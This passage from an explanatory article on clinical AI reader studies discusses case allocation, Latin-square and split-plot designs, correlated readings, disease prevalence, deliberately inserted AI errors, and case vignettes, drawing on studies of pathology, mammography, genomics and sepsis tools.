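| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |

The main imbalance is in scan 3, which accounted for four of the 15 readings with the ordinary viewer but only two of the 15 with NaviPath. If scan 3 was unusually hard, the ordinary viewer would look worse than it was. But the imbalance could not explain the gain in recall. Even if participants had found no mitoses on scan 3 and every mitosis on scans 2 and 4, it would have produced a difference of only 13 percentage points, compared with the 43 observed.

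The unequal allocation matters more for the time results. Participants took 161 seconds longer with NaviPath, but the p-value was 0.09. If scan 3 took five minutes less to read than the others, the unequal allocation would account for 40 of those seconds.

The paper nevertheless describes participants as more efficient with NaviPath, because the areas they visited contained 0.028 real mitoses per second of viewing, compared with 0.012 with the ordinary viewer. This is a reasonable measure of how well the tool directs attention. It does not show that a pathologist would finish a case sooner, and participants took longer on average with NaviPath.

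The comparison is clearest for scan 6, which three people read in each condition. The three who used the ordinary viewer took routes that barely overlapped, and all missed a piece of tissue with many mitoses. Two of the three who used NaviPath examined that piece. NaviPath is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but six people are too few to support a general conclusion.

### AICare: were the cases balanced as well as the order?

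In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) also gave readers different cases in each condition. Their tool, AICare, uses medical records to estimate a dialysis patient's risk of death within a year or the risk of premature birth in a twin pregnancy. It plots how the risk has changed over time and shows which test results contributed most.

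Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten patients in a session of 60 to 75 minutes, five with AICare and five from a plain summary of the same kind of data. Nine clinicians started with AICare and seven without it. The cases were short enough to fit in one session. Clinicians took an average of 118 seconds per case with AICare and 113 seconds without it, so all ten took less than 20 minutes on average.

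Zhu and colleagues state that they counterbalanced both the order of the conditions and the sets of cases. But their description of the procedure gives only the order, which could fit either of these schemes:

| | Fixed case order | Fixed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who start with AI | Set A with AI, then set B without | Set A with AI, then set B without |
| Clinicians who start without AI | Set A without AI, then set B with it | Set B without AI, then set A with it |

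With a fixed case order, about half the clinicians read each set with AI, so an easy set helps both conditions. With fixed pairing, every clinician reads set A with AI and set B without it. The order of the conditions is still balanced, but if set A is easier, the difference in difficulty looks like a benefit of AI. The researchers say they balanced the case sets, which suggests that they avoided fixed pairing, but a table of how many clinicians read each case in each condition would have shown whether they did.

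The answer affects how far the accuracy result can be trusted. The researchers compared accuracy only for the eight nephrology clinicians at one hospital, four of whom had started with AICare and four without. These clinicians were right in 29 of 40 readings (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it. If the same set of cases was always read with AICare, and that set was ten percentage points easier than the other, this alone would have produced the whole difference.

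The two sets can't have been perfectly matched. The paper lists five deaths among the ten patients from this hospital, while the AI's published accuracy on the same patients implies three. Both numbers are odd, so one set of five must have contained more deaths than the other. This doesn't change the conclusion much, because with a p-value of 0.62 the study provides little evidence of a gain in accuracy anyway.

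Some carryover also seems likely. One clinician who used AICare before working unassisted said that its emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking", because she usually concentrated on other test results. If she then paid more attention to sodium and parathyroid hormone in her five unassisted cases, the AI was still influencing her. A washout might not have removed that effect, since clinicians can remember a useful lesson much longer than a case.

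Zhu and colleagues checked whether the order affected trust in the AI, and found average ratings of 5.19 and 5.18 out of 7 in the two groups. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because with only nine people in one group and seven in the other, a real difference of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Latin squares: balancing three conditions

Reading every case in each of three conditions would triple the work. A Latin square avoids this by rotating sets of cases among readers. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, used a similar scheme to test ClinGeX, an AI agent that helps specialists interpret genetic test results. Readers worked with ClinGeX, with the general-purpose chatbot DeepSeek, or without AI, and could look things up online as usual in all three conditions.

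The study covered three tasks, each with 45 cases and its own 15 readers. Each reader assessed nine cases, three per condition, and never saw the same case twice. Three different people assessed each case, one in each condition. The following block would meet that description if the researchers repeated it five times with new readers and cases:

| | Cases 1–3 | Cases 4–6 | Cases 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
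| Reader 1 | No AI | DeepSeek | ClinGeX |
| Reader 2 | DeepSeek | ClinGeX | No AI |
| Reader 3 | ClinGeX | No AI | DeepSeek |

Every reader and every case appears equally often in each condition, so a skilled reader or an easy case can't favour one condition overall. Each reader does nine readings instead of the 135 needed to read all 45 cases in all three conditions. But the result for any single case is almost meaningless, because it has only one reading per condition, each by a different person.

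The share of answers that an expert panel judged substantially correct was:

| Task | No AI | DeepSeek | ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a genetic variant causes disease | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| Explaining a rare disease | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% |
| Choosing the next step for a cancer patient | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

These differences are large and similar across three tasks with different readers, so they would be hard to explain by the allocation of cases.

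Order is a little harder to balance. Zheng and colleagues randomized it, but three conditions have six possible orders, and 15 readers can't be divided equally among them. Researchers could instead assign five readers to each of the three orders in the table's rows, so that every condition came first, second and third equally often. But ClinGeX would then come straight after DeepSeek whenever it didn't come first, so any carryover from DeepSeek would affect ClinGeX more than the other conditions. Using all six orders equally often avoids this, but requires a multiple of six readers.

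The allocation also can't make up for a weak measurement. Readers completed their nine cases over two weeks and could stop and start, so the researchers did not use the platform's timestamps to measure working time and had readers estimate their average time per case afterwards. For the variant task, the median estimate was 60 minutes without AI and 15 with ClinGeX. The true time saving may well be large, but readers who liked the tool might have remembered it as faster than it was, as may have happened with the guessed times in the CrossPath study.

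### Without AI, then with it, in one pass

A reader can also answer without AI, then immediately see the AI's output and revise the answer. This design needs no washout and only one sitting, and the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case are the same for both answers. It also shows which answers changed.

But people sometimes correct themselves when they look again, even without AI. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% after readers see the AI's output. If it would have risen to 74% after a second look without AI, the tool contributed only six of the ten points. Researchers could measure the effect of a second look by asking readers to reconsider a random selection of cases without the AI's output. Readers who know that help is coming may also take less care over their first answer, which would make the AI look more useful than it is.

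This design can't show whether the AI saves time, because the assisted answer always comes after a full unassisted reading. It also tests one way of using the tool, in which the clinician commits to an answer first. *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* cites an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists' findings agreed more with the AI's when they saw its suggestions from the start. If a hospital plans to show the output from the start, a one-pass study could therefore underestimate both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice.

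### Split-plot designs: sharing the cases among groups

In a split-plot design, each group of readers has its own group of cases, which it reads both with and without AI. Suppose a mammography study has 36 readers and 200 patients. If every reader reads every case in both conditions, each does 400 readings. If the researchers instead form four groups, each with nine readers and 50 patients, each reader does 100.

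The next table uses the same invented variances as the earlier example of how readers and cases contribute to uncertainty.

| Arrangement | Readings per reader | Total readings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 readers, all 200 patients | 400 | 14,400 | 2.8 points |
| Four groups of nine readers, 50 different patients per group | 100 | 3,600 | 3.0 points |
| Nine readers, all 200 patients | 400 | 3,600 | 4.2 points |
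| 36 readers, the same 50 patients | 100 | 3,600 | 4.8 points |

The split-plot design cuts the number of readings by three-quarters but barely increases the standard error, because all 36 readers and all 200 patients are still in the study. Dropping readers or patients to save the same number of readings reduces precision much more. The design still needs many readers.

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) combined a split-plot design with most of the other precautions. The researchers recruited 61 readers from 17 countries and used scans from 360 men, 122 of whom had cancer likely to need treatment. They randomly formed six groups, each with 60 scans and 8 to 11 readers, while keeping them similar in readers' experience, the hospitals that supplied the scans and the proportion of cancers.

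Each reader first read half of the group's scans with AI and half without, in four alternating blocks. In principle, practice and fatigue therefore affected both conditions. Four weeks later, the readers read the same scans in a new order with the conditions switched. Each reader completed 120 readings, for a total of 7,320. If everyone had read all 360 scans twice, each reader would have completed 720 readings, for a total of 43,920.

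The average AUC rose from 0.882 without AI to 0.916 with it (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.018 to 0.049). Sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Less experienced readers gained 0.053 in AUC, compared with 0.018 for experts. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.947, higher than readers achieved with its help.

This is much stronger evidence than the studies with six or ten cases provide, and order effects are unlikely to explain it. But the groups could not have been much smaller, because with 60 scans each reader saw only about 20 cancers, the minimum in Gallas's rule of thumb.

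The study is less informative about how often the AI changed a reader's mind. Readers gave a different suspicion category in 1,195 of the 3,660 pairs of readings, or 33%. But readers also disagree with themselves when they see the same scan again without AI, and this design doesn't show how often. To find out, the researchers could have asked a few readers to read some scans twice without AI, though this would have required more readings.

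### Why the analysis has to keep related readings together

All these designs produce readings that are related because they share a reader or a case. An analysis that ignores this can make the evidence look weaker or stronger than it is.

The evidence for an effect looks weaker when the same readers work in both conditions but the analysis treats them as different people. Suppose four readers take 4, 8, 12 and 16 minutes without AI, and 3, 7, 11 and 15 minutes with it. If the eight times are treated as unrelated, the averages differ by one minute with a standard error of 3.7 minutes, which is no evidence of a difference. Comparing each reader's two times shows that all four were exactly one minute faster with AI.

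The NaviPath researchers used a rank-sum test, which treated their 30 readings as if each came from a different person. A test that paired each participant's two readings might have detected a difference in time more easily, though this is uncertain because the two readings were of different scans.

The evidence looks stronger than it is when one person supplies several readings in the same condition, as some people did in the xPath study. Suppose ten people each read ten cases with AI, and readings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3. For estimating average performance with the AI, the 100 readings are worth only about 27 independent ones:

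100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 27

Readings of the same case are similarly correlated, so if 61 people all misread one difficult scan, their errors are not 61 independent pieces of evidence about the AI.

There are several ways to take these relationships into account. Zheng and colleagues used a model of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = effect of condition + effect of reader + effect of case

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The model estimates how much readers and cases vary, and uses this to calculate how uncertain the effect of the condition is. It estimated the gain from ClinGeX over working without AI at 29.9, 29.6 and 33.4 percentage points in the three tasks (p = 0.013, 0.017 and 0.002), close to the raw differences.

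Twilt and colleagues used the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which is common in radiology. It calculates an AUC for each reader in each condition and then compares the AUCs. The comparison allows for correlation between readers of the same scans, whose AUCs tend to be higher if those scans happen to be easy and lower if they happen to be hard. In a split-plot study, this correlation exists only within a group, because readers in different groups have no scans in common. The analysis must therefore account for which group each reader belonged to.

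Several constructed cases can also come from the same patient. In the genomics study, the 45 rare-disease cases came from only 25 patients, because the researchers made several cases from some patients by changing the list of candidate variants. They never gave a reader two cases from the same patient, so no one could carry an answer over. But the statistical model had a term only for the case, so it treated cases from the same patient as if they were unrelated. The confidence intervals for that task are therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

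## Disease frequency and AI errors in the test set

About seven in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer. If researchers picked 60 mammograms at random for a one-hour session, they would expect 0.42 cancers, and about two-thirds of such sets would contain none (0.993^60 = 0.66). Researchers therefore enrich their test sets with diseased or difficult cases, often until about half the cases have the disease.

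Enriching the test set with diseased cases makes short sessions possible, but it changes how likely a positive reading is to be correct and may also change how readers behave. The frequency of AI errors can be unrepresentative too, because a small test set may contain none or far too many.

### How often a positive reading is right

Changing the mix of cases does not by itself alter sensitivity or specificity, but it does alter the positive predictive value, the share of positive readings that are correct. If p is the share of cases with disease:

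positive predictive value = sensitivity × p ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table shows 1,000 cases read with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Half the cases diseased | Seven in 1,000 diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases called diseased | 450 of 500 | 6.3 of 7 |
| Healthy cases called diseased | 50 of 500 | 99.3 of 993 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 6% |

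If 90% of a reader's cancer calls are correct in the session, only about 6% would be correct in the clinic at the same level of skill, because cancer is much rarer there.

A screening programme could not easily tolerate a high rate of false alarms. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 461,818 women, radiologists recalled 41.9 of every 1,000 women for further tests and found cancer in 6.2. About 15% of the recalls were therefore correct, which required a specificity of roughly 96%.

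### Do readers change when disease is common?

The arithmetic assumes that readers behave the same way whatever the mix of cases, but they may not. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Impact of 939 Chest Radiographs* reports Kundel's suggestion that readers who rarely see disease unconsciously try to avoid false alarms, and so also find fewer true cases. Researchers call such a change in behaviour the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases with disease.

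In 2003, Gur and colleagues tested radiologists on several kinds of abnormality at different prevalences and found no significant change in AUC. But *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted. These results are compatible, because a general rise in suspicion leaves the AUC unchanged.

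Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, found the same pattern in the reader study of digital and film mammography mentioned earlier. It was really five studies, each with 20 radiologists and a different mix of cases, all from women with dense breasts. In three of them, most of the women without cancer had had unremarkable mammograms. In the other two, nearly all had been hard enough to judge that doctors in the original trial had asked for more tests. The results for digital mammograms were:

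| Cases with cancer | Women without cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Mostly unremarkable | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| 27% | Mostly unremarkable | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| 46% | Mostly unremarkable | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |
| 26% | Mostly hard to judge | 71% | 41% | 0.65 |
| 45% | Mostly hard to judge | 75% | 36% | 0.63 |

As cancer became more common, radiologists recalled more women both with and without it, while the AUC barely moved. The choice of healthy cases mattered more. At about the same prevalence, using harder healthy cases lowered specificity by 18 points and the AUC by 0.07. A paper that reports only the share of cancers in its test set therefore omits an important factor, the difficulty of its healthy cases.

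The lowest prevalence in these studies was 13 times the 0.8% in the original trial. To get closer to clinical conditions, Evans and colleagues slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory in about three hours.

| | Clinic (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
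|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found seven.

A greater willingness to call cancer probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Under the bell-curve model applied earlier to the Norwegian readings, if that were the only change, the extra false alarms would come with a rise in sensitivity from 70% to about 77%, but the observed figure was 88%. The laboratory readers may also have searched more thoroughly. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but radiologists who know that someone will check every answer might still look harder. The experiment can't separate prevalence from the other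 differences between a clinic and a laboratory. Matching the laboratory's prevalence in the clinic wouldn't work because, as the researchers point out, radiologists would immediately notice if half their screening patients had cancer.

Another way to isolate expectation is to show all readers the same images and vary what they believe about them. Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 radiologists 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*. According to a news report, Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the researchers found no evidence that expectation affected the radiologists' interpretative skills. With so few readers and images, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

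The number of abnormal images readers expected affected their reading times. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* compares two experiments by Reed's team, in which some readers were told to expect nine abnormal images out of 30 and others 15 or 22. Readers spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on normal images when given the lowest number and 17 to 18 seconds when given the highest. An enriched session may therefore overestimate how long clinicians spend on healthy patients, and so how much time an AI tool could save them.

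Other experiments did find that decisions changed. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists searched 47 chest X-rays for cancer, and clinical histories that made disease seem more likely led them to raise more false alarms. Willis (2012) found that junior doctors' sensitivity and specificity in interpreting X-rays varied with prevalence, most plausibly because the doctors adjusted their threshold in response to earlier results.

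Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices adjusted their threshold to the prevalence only when they were told whether their answers were right. Readers in AI studies seldom get feedback during the test, but they may get it in training. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes experiments, mostly with baggage X-rays, in which a short period of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help people when targets later became rare. The mix of training cases could therefore affect the test readings too.

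### A newer test with AI

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compared reading in a clinic with reading in an enriched session, in a study that involved AI. Three radiologists read 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. They followed the usual Swedish system, in which two people read each mammogram and discuss any that either of them flags. They read the mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

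| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Session without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Session with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody told the radiologists how many cancers to expect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that they gradually realised cancer was common and became more willing to report it. This probably happened to some extent, but the original radiologists were different people and could see earlier mammograms and the women's histories. Without that information, radiologists in the session might have found harmless features suspicious. Everyone used the AI second, so the order may also explain part of the difference between the two sessions.

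The figures nevertheless show how enrichment could reverse the apparent effect of an AI tool. The manufacturer's score was converted to a yes-or-no answer at a threshold suited to ordinary screening, and the tool seems to have shifted the radiologists' balance of misses and false alarms towards its own. In the session, this meant they found fewer cancers with the tool, because they had found 81% without it and the AI found only 69%. Radiologists who started at 61%, as in the original screening, might have found more with the tool.

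### Too few AI errors, or too many

If an AI tool misses one cancer in ten, it has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of finding every cancer in a session that contains six. In such a session, readers who blindly accept its answers would look as good as readers who check them. In the BRAVE study, the AI was right about all 100 breast biopsies, so the biopsy results measure how well pathologists do when shown a correct answer, but not how they handle a wrong one.

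A few unlucky cases can also dominate the evidence of harm. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists read 115 biopsy slides from the larynx with and without AI. Thirty-nine of the slides contained invasive cancer, which gave 312 assisted readings of cancers. The pathologists missed the cancer in 35 of these readings, and the AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35.

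All 19 of these errors came from six slides on which the AI had missed the cancer. The pathologists misread these slides 40% of the time, compared with about 6% for cancers that the AI had identified. The tool would have looked safer if the test set had included three such slides instead of six. The 40% does not measure the harm caused by the AI, because the slides were hard. The same pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI in only five of the 19 readings.

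### Setting the error rate by design

Researchers can decide in advance how many AI errors to include, rather than leaving it to chance. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used 180 chest X-rays, 120 with a single nodule or mass and 60 without. They presented boxes on the images as the output of an AI tool, but the correct boxes came from existing expert annotations, and a radiologist placed the false ones by hand on structures often mistaken for nodules.

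| | Images | What the reader saw |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 96 | A box in the right place |
| Nodule | 12 | No box |
| Nodule | 12 | A box in the wrong place |
| No nodule | 48 | No box |
| No nodule | 12 | A false box |

The boxes had a sensitivity of 80% (96 of 120) and a specificity of 80% (48 of 60), and the researchers told the readers these figures. Three radiologists read every image with the boxes, then again without them at least two weeks later.

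| | Sensitivity without boxes | Sensitivity with boxes | Specificity without boxes | Specificity with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67.5% | 80.8% | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Radiologist 2 | 79.2% | 80.8% | 63.3% | 81.7% |
| Radiologist 3 | 60.0% | 79.2% | 96.7% | 86.7% |

With boxes, all three readers had a sensitivity close to the 80% that the researchers had chosen, but for different reasons. Radiologist 2 followed the boxes almost completely, finding 95 of the 96 correctly marked nodules but only two of the 24 without a correct box. Radiologist 1 found 17 of those 24. Radiologist 1's extra false alarms came mostly from images with no box, so false boxes can't have caused most of them. Everyone used the boxes in the first session, so the order of the sessions may explain some of the difference.

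Because the researchers knew which nodules had correct boxes, it is possible to estimate what would happen with a better or worse tool:

assisted sensitivity = AI sensitivity × share found when marked + (1 − AI sensitivity) × share found when not correctly marked

For radiologist 2, the two shares are 99% and 8%. This radiologist's sensitivity without boxes was 79%. An AI with 95% sensitivity would raise it to about 94%, while an AI with 60% sensitivity would lower it to about 63%. Whether the AI appears to help this radiologist therefore depends almost entirely on the sensitivity that the researchers chose for it.

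The estimate assumes that the radiologist would trust every tool equally, which is doubtful when radiologists know a tool's error rate. Hand-made AI errors can also be unrealistic. Matsumoto and colleagues assigned nodules to the groups at random, but a real AI tool tends to miss faint nodules, which people are likely to miss too.

A much smaller share of the boxes would also be correct in a population with little disease. In the session, 96 of 120 boxes were correct, or 80%. If seven people in 1,000 had a nodule and the AI made errors at the same rates, it would show about 205 boxes per 1,000 people, of which fewer than six would be correct. Radiologists who saw that many false boxes might soon ignore them.

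Some researchers make the AI wrong much more often than a usable product would be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. This is strong evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but how often they would in practice depends on how often a real tool is wrong.

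Volunteers without medical training make it easier to test rare disease and AI errors together. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) ran four experiments in which such volunteers each judged 300 mammograms in about half an hour. Thirty of the mammograms contained an inserted cancer. A computer message flagged 20 of these, along with 90 of the 270 healthy images, so it was right 67% of the time overall but only 18% when it flagged a cancer. The volunteers still relied on it too much. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present") and appeared only for suspected cancers. Radiologists might respond differently, but experiments like these could help researchers choose which designs to test on them.

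### Errors the AI corrects and errors it causes

An overall gain in accuracy can hide a considerable number of new mistakes. When the same person reads the same case twice, an error is corrected if the reader was wrong without AI and right with it, and induced if the reader was right without AI and wrong with it. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* reports both for a tool called LitePath. Four pathologists decided whether each of 120 lung cancers had started in the lung (primary) or spread there from elsewhere (metastatic). Two pathologists started with the AI and two without it, and they waited four weeks between readings. Together they produced 480 pairs of readings:

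| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 389 | 21 (induced) |
| Wrong without AI | 67 (corrected) | 3 |

The net gain was 46 readings, or 9.6 percentage points. The two junior pathologists made 52 of the corrections and 17 of the induced errors. As in the prostate MRI study, some of these changes would probably have happened without AI.

Half the cancers in the set were metastatic, and a hospital may see a different mix. To estimate the gain there, researchers can calculate the net effect separately for each type of case and weight it by how common that type is:

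net gain = p × (corrected − induced, as a share of metastatic readings) + (1 − p) × (the same for primary readings)

Here p is the share of metastatic cases in the hospital. Suppose the 67 corrections and 21 induced errors were divided like this (the division is invented, but the totals are real):

| | Metastatic (240 readings) | Primary (240 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 57 | 10 |
| Induced | 5 | 16 |
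| Net effect | +21.7% | −2.5% |

If only 10% of a hospital's cases were metastatic, the net gain would be 0.1 × 21.7 − 0.9 × 2.5, or almost zero. If the net effect were the same for both types of case, the gain would stay at 9.6 points whatever the mix. Papers should therefore report corrected and induced errors separately for diseased and healthy cases.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

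The mammography study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues provides real numbers for such a calculation. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had previously missed but missed 39 that they had previously found, a net loss of 23. They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women. In the session, this was a gain of 48 correct answers out of 758. Reweighting the results to seven cancers per 1,000 women gives:

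| | Cancers found per 1,000 women | False alarms per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Session without AI | 5.7 | 325 |
| Session with AI | 5.2 | 139 |
| Original screening | 4.3 | 16 |

These figures overstate how many false alarms AI would prevent. By these figures, AI would prevent 186 per 1,000 women and miss one extra cancer in about every 2,400 women, but the original radiologists raised only about 16 false alarms per 1,000 women. The estimate is too high because reweighting changed the mix of cases but kept the decisions of radiologists who were calling a third of healthy women suspicious.

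Reweighting works when the test set contains the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions and readers would treat each kind the same way in the clinic as in the study. Researchers can use it to correct the share of cancers, small tumours or cases that the AI gets wrong. It cannot correct for kinds of case that are missing from the set.

Disease can also look different where it is more common. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test detected disease in a diseased patient were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds that it cleared a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% and 81% at high prevalence.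 The pattern held across types of test, including blood tests, where a reader's expectations should matter less. One likely reason is that places with more disease also have sicker patients, whose disease is easier to detect. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how severe the disease is in both the test set and the clinic.

Reweighting can also make a small study very imprecise. In a 60-case session with 30 healthy cases, each false alarm counts as 33 per 1,000 women after reweighting. Even if a reader raised none, the true rate could be more than 90 per 1,000. An equal split may suit a comparison of AUCs, but estimating false alarms in screening requires many more healthy cases.

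Researchers could check whether readers behave the same at different disease frequencies by giving some readers a set in which 10% of cases have the disease and others a set in which 50% do, both drawn from the same pool. If sensitivity, specificity and the effect of the AI were similar in both groups, reweighting would be easier to justify, although 10% is still far above the frequency in screening. If they differed, the researchers would at least know the direction of the error.

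## Patient records and published cases rebuilt as written or interactive cases

Many clinical decisions depend on a patient's whole record rather than a single image. To fit such a decision into a short session, researchers can condense the record into a one-page vignette or build an interactive case in which readers have to ask for each piece of information. In both formats, someone has put the patient into words, whereas a cropped slide still shows real tissue. This matters especially when one of the readers is a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, which works mainly with text.

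### How a record becomes a vignette

For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) wrote six vignettes about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They based the vignettes on patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records open to approved researchers. The paper includes the full text of every vignette.

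The researchers began by choosing when in a patient's stay the vignette would stop, which affects the decision the reader faces. One patient, whom they call Deborah Walker, is 64 and on a ventilator with pneumonia. Her vignette stops on the morning after she entered intensive care, when her blood pressure is falling despite a drug to raise it. The reader has to decide on her fluids and drugs for the next four hours. If the vignette had stopped a day earlier, the main question might have been whether she needed a ventilator.

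The researchers then had to select facts, because a vignette describes one decision in about a page, while the records used to develop the AI covered an average of 30 four-hour periods per patient, or about five days. They took the numbers from the database's tables, and the history, examination and scan findings from the discharge note.

Finally, they removed what happened next. Deborah Walker's liver tests and cultures (laboratory tests for bacteria) are "pending", and the vignette omits whether she survived.

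Hindsight is hard to remove completely from a case based on a discharge note, because doctors write the note at the end of the stay. All six vignettes describe the patient's antibiotics as appropriate, although in five of them the blood cultures are still pending, so a doctor could not yet have been sure that the drugs suited the bacteria. This probably did little harm, because the study was about fluids and blood pressure, and the wording kept readers from worrying about the antibiotics. In a study of antibiotic choice, it would have given away the answer. One precaution is to have one person delete everything recorded after the chosen moment and another, who doesn't know the outcome, write the summary.

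### What a vignette does for the reader

On a ward, a doctor has to find the relevant numbers and notice which ones are changing. The vignette puts them side by side, so the reader sees at once that Deborah Walker's average blood pressure is 57, down from 63 four hours earlier. The reader still has to pick out some findings, such as her dangerously low sodium level of 109, which appears without comment in a table of nine results.

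Using rebuilt cases saves a lot of time. Physicians in the sepsis study took a median of 106 seconds per case and 18 minutes for the whole session. Partly for this reason, 228 physicians completed the study, compared with 12 who took part in the xPath study.

But a vignette also leaves out what a doctor would learn at the bedside. Of the 158 participants who wrote comments, 22 said they would rely on further details, such as an examination of how much fluid the patient was carrying. Ten said that in practice they would keep reassessing the patient.

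These omissions can favour a language model. Deborah Walker's chest X-ray appears as a one-line description, so somebody has already interpreted it. The model gets the whole case as text, the form it handles best, while the doctor can no longer look at the patient. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argue that neatly packaged vignettes risk overstating a model's competence, for instance by hiding its tendency to settle on a diagnosis too early or order too many tests.

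A vignette could also understate what AI adds. A model can read five days of notes in seconds, much faster than a doctor can. If the tool's main benefit is finding a forgotten test result, a study won't measure that benefit when its vignette already gives everyone the result.

The best-known vignette trial of a language model, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six previously unpublished vignettes based on real patients. Graders scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16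 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

Sivaraman and colleagues cite that trial as an example of doctors relying too little on accurate advice. Their own participants did the opposite and made much better decisions than the AI advising them.

### Six sepsis decisions without a single correct answer

Doctors treat low blood pressure in sepsis with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. But too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*). Guidelines don't settle which to use first, especially for patients who also have heart or kidney disease.

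The AI in the vignette study searched the database for the 100 patients most similar to the one in question. It calculated the share who had died after each of 12 treatments (four options for fluid combined with three for vasopressors) and favoured the treatment with the lowest share. Because doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, this method can make gentler treatments look safer than they are. The researchers compared only patients with similar severity scores, but that probably removed only part of the problem.

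The researchers first checked the AI against the records of 6,928 other patients. To estimate how patients would have fared on its advice, they gave more weight to those whose doctors had happened to do what the AI would have recommended. On a scale that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness, the AI's advice scored 2.97 points higher than the original doctors' decisions. Among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers then chose complex cases for the vignettes because they expected advice to make little difference in simple ones. The experiment therefore tested the AI on the kind of case where it had scored lower than doctors, and little can be concluded from it about ordinary sepsis.

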